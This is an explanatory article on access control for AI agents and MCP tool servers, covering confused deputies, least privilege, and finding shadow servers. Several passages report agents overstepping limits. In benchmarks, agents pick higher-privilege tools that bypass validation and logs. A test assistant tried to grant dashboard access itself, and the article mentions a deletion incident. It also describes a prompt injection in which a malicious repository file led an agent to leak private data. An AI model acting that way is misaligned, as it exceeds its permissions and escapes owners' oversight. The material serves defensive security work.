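# Explicit authorisation and implicit server-level access for AI agents and their tools

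## What a tool call passes through, and whose permission it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a named operation the agent can call, such as "read a file" or "issue a refund". The agent generally sends its request to a tool server, a separate program that offers a set of tools and executes the calls. The server usually holds the credentials (keys, tokens or accounts) for the systems the tools use.

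Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what. Most of its ideas come from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. They fit agents awkwardly because one call passes through several programs, and the permission finally used may belong to none of the people who wanted the action. In the simplest arrangement, called server-level access, anyone who can reach the tool server can use everything that the server's credential permits. Explicit authorisation allows access only where a recorded grant names the caller, the tool and the limits. Shared credentials are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared keys, against 21.9% that give agents their own identities.

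### One refund, step by step

An online shop, for example, might have a support agent. A customer signs in to the website and writes that order 4417, which cost £38, arrived broken and she wants a refund.

The website has checked the customer's password, so the shop's software has identified her. It passes her message to the agent program, which gives it to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model produces a short piece of structured text containing the tool name `issue_refund`, an order number and an amount. This text is only a proposal, and nothing has checked it yet.

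The agent program sends the proposal to the tool server in a request, along with a token that identifies the agent. The server verifies the token, then calls the payment system with the shop's payment key. The payment system verifies the key, which identifies the tool server. It then confirms that the key covers refunds and pays out £38.

The customer, the agent and the server each had their identity checked, but only the server had its permission checked. No step established that this customer may have order 4417 refunded, or that the support agent may issue refunds at all. The payment system could not have checked either, since it received a valid key, an order reference and an amount, but nothing about who had asked. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to the fact that the user, the program that chooses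 the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

### The messages and the tokens

Many agent programs and tool servers exchange these requests in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026. Two of its messages matter here, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines both. With `tools/list`, the client (the part of the agent program that talks to the server) requests the tools on offer, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. With `tools/call`, the client names one tool and supplies the arguments. Slightly abridged, the refund call looks like this:

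```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN-OF-SUPPORT-AGENT

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 38},
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
             {"name": "support-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The `clientInfo` field near the end doesn't prove identity, because the client fills it in itself and any program could write "support-agent" there. The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends the field but doesn't require it. Proof of identity, if there is any, comes in the `Authorization` line. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes the whole authorisation mechanism optional. It tells servers that exchange messages with the agent over a local input and output channel to take their credentials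 from their environment, meaning the settings somebody started the program with.

Servers that do use the mechanism follow OAuth, a family of standards for tokens that give a program limited access on somebody's behalf. OAuth has three roles that matter for the refund:

- The *client* requests access. Here it is the agent's MCP client.
- The *authorization server* issues the tokens, after consulting the user if necessary.
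- The *resource server* accepts tokens and carries out requests. Here it is the tool server.

A token may carry scopes, which are named labels for the operations it covers, such as `files:read`.

Under MCP's OAuth rules, a tool server must accept only tokens issued for its own use and must not pass other tokens through. The agent handling the refund therefore cannot send a payment-system token for the server to forward, and the server needs a separate credential for the payment system. It could obtain one for each customer, but the shop in the example has taken the quicker option of putting one key in the server's configuration and using it for everybody.

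### Authentication without authorisation

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may have what it requests. Both definitions go back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal, in their usage, is the entity that holds permissions and is therefore the one to hold accountable.

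Web servers use different status codes for failed authentication and failed authorisation. In MCP, a server returns 401 when a token is missing or invalid and 403 when the token is valid but its permissions are insufficient. The official name of 401, "Unauthorized", is confusing because the code reports an authentication failure. A tool server that checks only whether tokens are valid never returns 403, because it doesn't check permissions.

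If the customer types 4418, by mistake or on purpose, and order 4418 belongs to somebody else, the shop refunds an order she never placed. All three authentication checks succeed, because her password is correct, the agent's token is valid, and the payment key is genuine and covers refunds. The shop might also run a marketing agent that connects to the same tool server to read order histories. That agent holds a valid token and can also call `issue_refund`.

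A careful programmer might have made the refund tool check who owns the order, but nothing guarantees this. MCP requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but does not specify what those are. A valid token alone does not establish whose authority a tool call exercises, for what task, through which chain of delegation, or against which system. Surapani and colleagues argue that the authorisation decision should be made at the time of the call and should take all four into account, in addition to the credential's name.

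### Least privilege

The best-known rule for limiting access is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in the 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

When a program acts for several parties, the principle of least privilege has to apply to each request as well as to the program. The tool server's job is to issue refunds for every customer of the shop, so even the smallest set of privileges it needs includes refunding any order. The payment key should allow only refunds, but that restriction doesn't change what happens when the customer types 4418.

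The same paper gives an example of such a design, for course grades. One program has complete access to an instructor's grade records, which nobody else can access directly. The program has three entry points. Students may call a procedure that returns their own grade or the class distribution, teaching assistants may call another that adds new grades but cannot change old ones, and only the instructor may call the procedure that reads and writes anything. A tool server is built the same way, with tools as the entry points, but server-level access includes no record of who may call which tool.

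### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what goes wrong when a program holds permissions from more than one source. Its "nearly true story" comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL, and one day a user gave that name for the debugging file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

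Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. If the compiler refused every output file in SYSX, it would turn away people with legitimate access to that directory. If it refused the name BILL, it would protect one sensitive file and need a new rule for each of the others. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters", carries authority from each, and cannot keep the two apart. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

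The refund for order 4418 is the same accident. The payment key corresponds to the licence and the order number to the file name. The customer supplies the order number, and the server uses its own permission to do something that she could not have done alone. At Tymshare a user typed the file name, but an agent's model composes the arguments from all the text it is given, which may include order notes or an email from a stranger, so someone other than the customer may have picked order 4418. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) as a variant of the confused deputy.

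Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for one attack on servers that relay requests to outside services, in which a malicious client obtains an authorization code without the user's proper consent. Hardy's problem is wider, so a server that isn't vulnerable to that attack can still refund the wrong order.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens for anyone recognised as worthy. A Unix program uses ambient authority when it opens a file. It gives the file's name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. The tool server also uses ambient authority if its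 code attaches the payment key to every outgoing call, regardless of who caused the call. Miller and colleagues conclude that a program that cannot tell its authorities apart cannot tie each one to a purpose, and so cannot safely use any of them on another party's behalf.

Their remedy, and Hardy's, is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and permits its use. Hardy's compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass on, and the compiler could not write to it using the name alone. In the shop, the customer's session would carry a capability for refunding order 4417, and the server would use that instead of an order number and a general key.

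An old objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke one after granting it. Miller and colleagues answer that the owner can instead hand out an intermediary that forwards requests, and later disable it. They concede that a program holding several capabilities becomes a confused deputy again if it tries each in turn until one works. Hardy, whose company built an operating system on capabilities, and Miller and colleagues are all advocates of the approach, and few people will rebuild a payment system to use it. But their explanation of the confused deputy problem holds even if one rejects capabilities as the solution.

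An OAuth token makes authorisation partly explicit. The client selects and presents it, so authority on that step is not ambient. But a token typically covers a kind of operation, such as refunds, while the order number is passed separately as an ordinary argument. MCP's guidance for tool designers covers a similar case, the identifiers that a server issues so that later calls can refer to a shopping basket or an open transaction. For servers that authenticate their callers, the guidance calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check the caller's authorisation against it on every call. The server needs to check the caller's authorisation for an order number in the same way.

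### The same refund under two rules

Everything that follows turns on which of two rules decides a call.

- *Server-level access:* the call goes through if the caller can reach the server and the server's credential permits the operation.
- *Explicit authorisation:* the call goes through if a current grant names this caller and this tool, the arguments fall within its limits, and the server's credential permits the operation.

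Under server-level access, the caller's identity may appear in a log, but it does not affect whether the call is allowed. Every caller can use a new tool on the server as soon as somebody installs it, whereas under explicit authorisation nobody can use it until somebody writes a grant.

The shop's grant might name the support agent, acting for a signed-in customer, as the *holder* and `issue_refund` as the *tool*. Its *limits* would be orders placed by that customer, up to £50 each. Its *owner* would be the head of customer service, and it would *expire* on 31 March 2027. This example assumes that this is the only grant for the tool, the payment key covers all refunds, and the refund tool has no checks of its own.

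| Call to `issue_refund` | Server-level access | Explicit authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent, order 4417, £38 | Paid | Paid |
| Support agent, order 4418, another customer's | Paid | Refused: outside the limits |
| Marketing agent, order 4417, £38 | Paid | Refused: no grant |
| Support agent, order 4417, £38, in April 2027 | Paid | Refused: grant expired |

Both rules give the same result for a legitimate call, so a shop that tests its agent only on ordinary refunds will not find out which rule it has. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point more generally in 1975, writing that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because it seldom includes attempts to use them.

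The refusal for order 4418 also depends on the server learning who the customer is from a source the model cannot write to, such as the token or the shop's login system. If the agent sends the customer number as an argument, the model fills it in, and a model that has picked up the wrong order can also supply that order's customer number.

The payment system receives the same key under either rule, and nothing in the request shows which rule the tool server applied, so the check has to happen before the server presents the key.

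## Why server-level access leaves gaps

A tool server has server-level access unless someone builds something narrower. Authorisation was already optional in the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol and remains optional in the specification of 28 July 2026, so the protocol has spread without requiring it. Local servers, which an agent program starts on its own machine and communicates with over standard input and output ("stdio"), take their credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth.

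Implicit server-level access is reasonable for a local server, since someone who has just started a program on their own laptop gains little from logging in to it. The user pastes a key into a settings file, the server reads it at startup, and every call uses that key until the server stops. Callers present no credentials for the server to check.

Remote servers that use OAuth receive a token with every request, but the rules for requesting scopes can produce broad tokens. If a client sends a request without a token, the server should return a list of the scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope the server advertises. Under the Model Context Protocol, the advertised list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but a developer can list every scope. When a later operation requires another scope, the client requests a new token that covers the new scope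 and all the earlier ones, so this procedure never removes scopes.

A simpler reason for broad access is that it gets a pilot working. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes the temptation to get an assistant running quickly by lending it a shared administrator account "so the demo works". *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) works through an example on GitHub, the code-hosting service. One common type of GitHub token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. The user could make a narrower token for that task, but the next might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after might involve another repository.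 Making a new token each time interrupts the user, who can avoid this by using the broad token, which never produces an error message.

Excess permissions tend to remain once granted. They mostly go unused, so nobody has a reason to notice them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts, mostly for building and testing code).

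### The gaps one at a time

Otsuka and colleagues list six authorisation failures in MCP, including the confused deputy, drawn from published work on threats to agents. The list fairly describes servers whose developers never wrote scope checks for individual operations, but its wording sometimes makes the other five failures sound like fixed properties of the protocol. For instance, they write that an agent which has authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool there, although an MCP server may require a particular scope for a particular operation and return 403 to a token that lacks it.

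The simplest gap is the lack of a permission check on each tool. A typical server verifies the caller, looks up the function with the requested name and runs it. Checking whether this caller may use this tool takes separate code, and the tools work without it. If the shop's server also offers `change_price` for the agent that manages the catalogue, the support agent can change prices too, because its token is valid.

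The support agent's model will also receive the name and description of `change_price`, since `tools/list` normally returns these for every tool. Otsuka and colleagues count this broad discovery as a separate failure, because text planted in a conversation can then steer the model towards tools it should never have been shown. Hiding a tool helps a little, but a client can still send a `tools/call` with a name that was not on its list. Some servers used to tailor the list to each connection, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), lists no longer vary in that way.

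The server often cannot tell its callers apart. Several programs may share one key, or a local server may require no token, and the name a client gives for itself does not prove its identity. Suppose the shop's support agent and a nightly stock script use the same key, and a bug makes the script start issuing refunds. To shut out the script, the shop has to change the key, which also stops the support agent. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes the lack of mandatory mutual authentication between client and server. Toyoda and Leung also co-wrote the list by Otsuka and colleagues, so the two catalogues are not independent evidence.

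Another gap comes from running all the tools in one process. The shop's server might hold the payment key, the customer database password and the company email login in the same environment. A postcode lookup tool needs none of them, but if a flaw in its code lets an attacker take over the process, the attacker gets all three. Otsuka and colleagues describe the result as the union of every tool's permissions.

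Tools can also do harm in combination, even when their code has no flaws. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but an agent that has both and also reads messages from strangers could send private data to the wrong person. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this danger comes from the agent's combined capabilities and does not show up in any single call. A check that looks at one call at a time could therefore approve every step of the leak.

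The logs may not show who requested an action. The payment system records the key it received, which belongs to the tool server. If four refunds go to the same card, all four appear in the payment log under the server's key, and the server's own log may list four calls to `issue_refund` without identifying a customer or an agent. Vuppala's article gives a similar example, in which an invented employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses an administrator's account, the grant looks legitimate, the log shows a service account, and nothing records who wanted the access or who approved it.

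Forwarding the caller's own token to the payment system would not fix this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids it and warns that a server which accepts tokens issued for other services may be unable to distinguish its clients, and that downstream logs may then show the wrong source. The July revision partly helps by describing a standard way to attach tracing identifiers to requests, so that an operator can match log entries from different programs that belong to the same piece of work, but the identifiers don't prove who started it.

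Even a log that correctly identified every caller would not record why each call was allowed. Suppose a customer clicks "yes" to a refund of £38, and the model then proposes that refund and a £20 goodwill payment. Both calls arrive at the server with the same token, so the server can't tell which one she agreed to. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the user's consent, the policy decision or the chain of people and programs behind it.

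### Measuring caller identity confusion

In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how many published servers fail to tie permission to the caller, a fault they call caller identity confusion. A server with this fault obtains permission during one caller's legitimate use, keeps it, and then applies it to calls from anyone else. In their threat model, a legitimate user has already authorised the server, and an attacker can send it `tools/call` requests over the network. The attacker steals no credential and does not control the server.

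The researchers collected 6,137 server projects written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from two existing datasets. More than two thirds of these came from three online marketplaces. Most were obscure: 5,246 fell in the lowest popularity band, with no more than 50 stars on GitHub. The researchers then wrote a program, MCPAuthChecker, that examines a server in three steps:

1. It finds the tools. Developers register them in many different ways, so the program looks for the points in the code where a `tools/call` request sets off a concrete operation.
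2. It follows the code from each tool to anything sensitive, such as running a command, opening a file, contacting another service or controlling a device. Along each path it looks for a permission check and for any sign that the check depends on the caller.
3. Where the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server and sends it test calls through a proxy. If a sensitive operation succeeds without a refusal or a request for authorisation, the existing permission evidently covers the call.

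The first two steps are static analysis, in which the program reads the code without running it. Only selected tools went through the third step. The researchers ran all the live tests on their own equipment.

Of the 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) had insecure authorisation. Huang and colleagues sort the faults into three classes:

- *AuthNone:* the tool performs no authorisation check before or during the call. The shop's refund tool would pay anyone who could reach it.
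- *AuthCache:* the server authorises once, perhaps at startup, then stores the result and reuses it. A manager's login on Monday morning would cover everyone's refunds for the rest of the week.
- *AuthRuntime:* the tool does check while it runs, but relies on shared information in memory or on partial checks that it applies inconsistently. The server might remember that "a manager is logged in" and let another caller's refund through on the strength of it.

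The paper also breaks down its results by server type and popularity. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 46.4%, because the classes overlap and the percentages imply a base of about 5,400 servers.

To find out how often MCPAuthChecker makes mistakes, the researchers checked its output by hand on a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. In the table below, recall is the share of real cases that the program found.

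| Task | Recall, Python | False positives, Python | Recall, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 94.08% | 7.40% | 100.00% | 8.04% |
| Detecting authorisation | 92.30% | 4.20% | 90.10% | 4.80% |
| Detecting sensitive capabilities | 94.00% | 9.00% | 96.00% | 8.00% |

These errors could make the 46.4% figure too high or too low. The program counts a secure server as insecure if it misses a permission check, and an insecure server as secure if it misses a fault. At these error rates, the true share might differ by a few percentage points, but the fault would still be common.

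How the servers are deployed matters more. Huang and colleagues studied code from public repositories, and somebody may run an insecure server only on a private laptop, or behind another program that does the checking. The 46.4% is therefore a proportion of published projects, not the proportion of running servers that a stranger could use. Measuring that would take surveys of internet-facing servers. The researchers also say the fault is not in the MCP specification itself, which lets developers store and reuse authorisation without specifying whose calls it should cover.

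In a smaller check of 87 popular MCP projects, each with over 1,000 stars, the researchers found 8 with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Two of the eight cases were already known, the developers of a third had fixed it in the latest release, and the other five were still going through private disclosure. Elsewhere in the collection, they found servers that would let any caller operate a browser, a mouse and a keyboard, and others that would let any caller use a company's messaging or cloud accounts. Because the outside service receives valid credentials, it cannot distinguish misuse from ordinary work.

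Their suggested remedy is for the server to open a session when a client first introduces itself, record who the client is, and check later calls against that session. The July revision removed both protocol-level sessions and the introductory exchange, so this remedy no longer fits the current protocol. A server that follows the current rules has to identify the caller from each request, and where it uses OAuth, the token in that request is the natural source. The revision doesn't fix AuthCache, though, because a server can still load one messaging key at startup and use it for every caller.

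### Agents use the surplus

Spare permissions matter mainly because agents use them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say that agents often pick an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do, and cite an experiment in which 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment, which used a set of 544 simulated tasks called ToolPrivBench.

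Each task comes with six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges. Any one of them can complete the task, so the agent never needs the higher-privilege tools. One task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual validation, notifications and logs. A higher-privilege tool writes directly to the database and bypasses all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, followed by human reviewers, checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient. GPT-5.2 was also one of the eleven models tested.

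The simulation also injects temporary faults, such as connection errors, into calls to the ordinary tools. The agent has five turns to retry, switch to another tool or stop. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent calls a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones.

The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors often led models to switch to higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to one in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

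In October 2026 another team reran all 544 tasks on eight models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the original instructions as their baseline. Seven of their models had been in the first experiment:

| Model | Over-privileged, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged, rerun | Any higher-privilege call, rerun |
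|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Two of the models that had exceeded 30% fell well below it, so the count of "6 of 11" is not stable. Parkinson and colleagues caution that tool order, settings and model hosting differed between the two experiments. Llama's low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because after its first error it often called a nonexistent tool and so never reached a stronger one.

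The last column shows a weakness in the original measure. It stops counting higher-privilege calls against an agent once every ordinary tool has returned an error, even though each would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 scores only 18.0% on the original measure, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks.

For some models, high rates like these depend on something going wrong. Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 56.6% of tasks with artificial errors and 8.1% without them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative, the rates were 63.4% and 6.1%. Llama's rate was the same with and without errors, and there are no error-free results for the five larger models. A pilot run while every service is working may therefore give little idea of what an agent does when one goes down.

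Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much more likely to refuse. The rate of over-privileged tool use fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. The tasks in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so the agent has no reason to refuse them, and the problem is how it carries them out.

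Telling the agent about privileges works better. Parkinson and colleagues labelled every tool with its privilege level and instructed the models to prefer the least privileged. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of tasks without using a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. But five of the eight models did so on less than a third of tasks under every combination of labels and instructions. They recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement and warn against relying on them alone.

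Both experiments used simulated tools, short tasks and models that are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may not carry over to a current agent in a real company. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the newer Sonnet 5.5 to draft their privilege labels. Real agents do behave this way, however. Vuppala reports that a test assistant built to file access requests learned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, it skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Surplus permission has also caused lasting damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

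In all these simulated tasks, the agent was allowed to use any of its six tools, which is server-level access on a small scale. If an enforced grant had covered only the three ordinary tools, no higher-privilege call could have succeeded, regardless of which model the agent used.

### One user and one local server

One could reasonably object that these gaps mostly affect companies with many users and agents. Someone who runs one agent and one tool server on a laptop is the only caller. The server uses their own access to reach their own files, and they already know that every request came from them. A register of grants would be unnecessary paperwork, since they would be its only reader.

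The objection is right for some set-ups. One example is a server that communicates over stdio and has tools for searching and reading a folder of the owner's notes. Model Context Protocol recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client that started them. A grant that named the caller would add nothing here, because there is only one caller and no shared system that needs a record of who did what. The worst possible error is reading the wrong note.

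This case holds only while every call comes from that one person's wishes and nobody else can make or influence one. Changing the transport may be enough to end it. If the owner switches the server from stdio to HTTP so that a second program can use it, other processes on the machine and malicious web pages open in the browser may also be able to reach it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that such servers require a token or restrict the connection in some other way. The case also ends if a colleague starts using the server or a scheduled script calls it overnight.

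The risk of adding a tool that reads other people's text is easier to overlook, because the server still has only one caller. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a developer's agent read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository. The text redirected the agent to a second tool, which sent out sensitive data from private repositories. The calls would have passed an identity check because they came from the developer's own agent. A token limited to reading the public repository would have blocked access to the private ones.

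Even when no outsider is involved, a server's only user can lose data if an agent responds to an error by using a more powerful tool. A user who owns everything the server can reach may accept that risk. But if that user adds the password for a company database, the risk extends to colleagues who never agreed to it, even though the server still runs on one laptop and has one user.

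## Finding the agents, tool servers, tools and credentials in use

Nobody can write a grant for a tool server they don't know about. Shadow IT is software that people use at work without approval, and a shadow server is a tool server used in this way. The *MCP Top 10*, a beta list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes shadow servers. The people who run them usually just want to get their work done and may not know that a policy exists.

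### Where to look

The configuration files of agent programs are the best place to start. Many of these programs keep a list of their tool servers in such a file, with either the command that starts a local server or the address of a remote one. A developer at the shop who once tested refunds on a laptop might still have this entry:

```
{"mcpServers": {
   "shop-tools": {
     "command": "npx",
     "args": ["-y", "shop-tools-server@1.4.2"],
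     "env": {"PAYMENT_KEY": "(the key itself)"}}}}
```

One configuration entry identifies the tool server, its version and a credential. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the files that usually hold these entries on Windows. Cursor uses `.cursor/mcp.json`, Codex uses `.codex/config.toml`, Claude Code uses `.claude.json` and Claude Desktop uses `claude_desktop_config.json`, while VS Code and Copilot both use files named `mcp.json`. Many programs also read a file inside the current project, such as `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json`, so the search has to cover code repositories too. The paper's detector reads only the files in users' own folders, so it misses servers declared in project files.

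A configuration file shows what somebody set up, which may no longer be in use. On one workstation, the detector found folders left behind by three tools that were no longer installed. An earlier version of the detector also reported a Copilot program that was not installed, because another product had started using the same folder.

A home-made agent may be a script of a few dozen lines with no configuration file, and a software inventory will list only the Python interpreter that runs it. In tests by Canale and Soulis, such a script left two traces, a command shell and a connection to a model provider. Ordinary developer scripts also run commands and open connections, and a rule based only on this pattern flagged four of nine harmless workloads. Their detector also checks whether the remote service is a known AI service. It flagged none of the nine and found each of 12 test agents in most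 runs. The tests favoured the detector, because every scan came within seconds of the agent starting and Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after seeing some of the same tests.

Servers that don't run on anyone's laptop may appear in the organisation's cloud accounts. The search should cover running containers, virtual machines and functions, as well as service identities, which are accounts for programs. Microsoft's *MCP09* recommends tagging every computing resource with its approval, owner and security review date. Administrators can then search for resources that lack these tags. The cloud account shows where a server runs and which identity it uses, but not which agents call it. A container name such as `test-api-2` may not show what the container does either. The account also won't include a server that a developer put on an outside hosting service under a personal login.

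When an employee lets an assistant read a mailbox or a customer database through OAuth, the office or business software records the consent. An administrator can usually list the applications, the users who agreed and the scopes they granted. This record may be the only trace of an agent that runs entirely on a supplier's computers. However, Obsidian Security, a vendor, points out that tool servers connected through a configuration file don't appear in an identity provider's list of connected applications. A server that uses a fixed key leaves no consent record either.

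Outgoing network traffic can reveal remote servers that the earlier steps missed. Searching the logs for addresses containing "mcp" is easy but misses servers at ordinary addresses such as `https://tools.example.com/api`. In *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe a better signal, the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. Clients that follow the July revision send it with every request. They also put the method and tool name in headers, so a log can record who called which tool on which server. This detection is part of a Cloudflare product and works only on traffic that the company's gateway decrypts. It misses local servers, laptops on other networks and programs that don't send the header.

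Some of the connections it finds will be to servers that nobody has approved. Others will be to approved servers, from employees who connect directly instead of through the company's portal, which logs calls and lets administrators choose which tools to offer. Gerstenhaber and Johnson treat these as separate problems. Someone has to decide whether to approve an unknown server, while an approved one needs to reject direct connections.

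Traffic logs also miss servers that nobody is calling. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends that organisations regularly scan their own networks for tool servers. Servers can change ports, so the guidance suggests comparing each scan with the last.

The next step is to look for stored secrets, which scanners can find in repositories, configuration files, build scripts and the settings of running programs. A key usually shows which system issued it, and finding the same key in two places links programs that seemed unrelated. Token Security, a vendor, matches each key in a configuration file to the identity it belongs to and hides the value in its results. An inventory should also hide key values, so that nobody can steal keys from it. Scanning misses short-lived tokens that a program obtains while running, and finding out what each key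 permits takes separate work.

Interviews with the people who built pilots come last, because by then the questions can be specific. "Did you create this payment key in March?" gets a better answer than "Do you use AI agents?" Only people can explain what an agent is for, who depends on it, and whether a server that is switched off will be turned on again. Some builders have left the company, and others will not say. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI at work. Telling builders that the systems they disclose won't always be removed may help. The same paper cites a study of 27 shadow systems in which organisations phased out some, replaced others and kept the rest under proper management.

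### Three lists of one server's tools

Each server then needs a list of its tools. There are three ways to get one:

- *Ask the running server.* Send `tools/list` and collect every page of the answer. This gives the tools the server offers to that caller at that moment.
- *Read its code.* Find every place where the code registers a tool. This can include tools that are switched off or that the server doesn't offer to the caller who asked.
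- *Read its call logs.* Collect the tool names from past `tools/call` requests, with the caller, the date and the result. This gives the tools that callers have tried to use.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a scanner that queries a server for its tools if it can start the server, and otherwise reads the server's code. This is a sensible way to get some answer for every server, but it produces only one list of tools each time. Comparing the list from the running server with the list from its code would be informative, because the two can differ.

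| In `tools/list` | In the code | In the logs | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Nobody used the tool in the period that the logs cover, so it may be unnecessary |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | The server creates the tool while running, or runs a different version of the code |
| No | Yes | No | The tool is switched off, faulty or hidden from this caller |
| No | Yes | Yes | Somebody uses a tool that the server hides, or the server has stopped offering it |
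| No | No | Yes | A past version had the tool, the server created it temporarily, or a caller tried a name that doesn't exist |

In the last two rows, it is important whether the logged calls succeeded. If the shop's server hides `change_price` from the support agent but the log contains successful calls to it from that agent, the filter only removes the tool from the list the agent sees and doesn't block calls to it.

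An innocent fault can also make a tool list copied from an agent program's menu shorter than the server's own. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of reported bugs, includes 19 in which clients could not properly find or use a tool that the server defined. In 16 of them, the server had registered the tool incorrectly. In the other three, the tool was registered correctly but clients still didn't show it, for reasons including client-side filtering.

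Automated code analysis can miss tools. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which examined 200 projects by hand, found that existing code analysers mainly recognise the simplest ways of registering a tool. In an audit reported in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an automatic extractor missed 131 of 319 destructive tools, often because the code registered them through wrappers or generated them from tables.

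NSA says that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. A company that builds its inventory from software inside its agent programs will miss any program without that software, as the vendor Speakeasy says of its own product.

Tools that exist only some of the time are the hardest to list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples: a code editor's server that offers different tools for different types of file, tools that appear once a user grants a permission, and plug-ins that a server loads from an outside registry while running. Someone reading the code may find the loader but no tool names. In that case, the inventory should record where the server loads tools from, who can change that source, and the tool names seen so far.

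Asking the server once is not enough to find such tools, because its list of tools can still vary between callers, though no longer between connections. Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, documentation for one of its software kits, tells developers not to share a stored list between callers if it differs between them. The searcher therefore has to request the list using each agent's identity, and request it again after a user grants a permission or somebody installs a plug-in.

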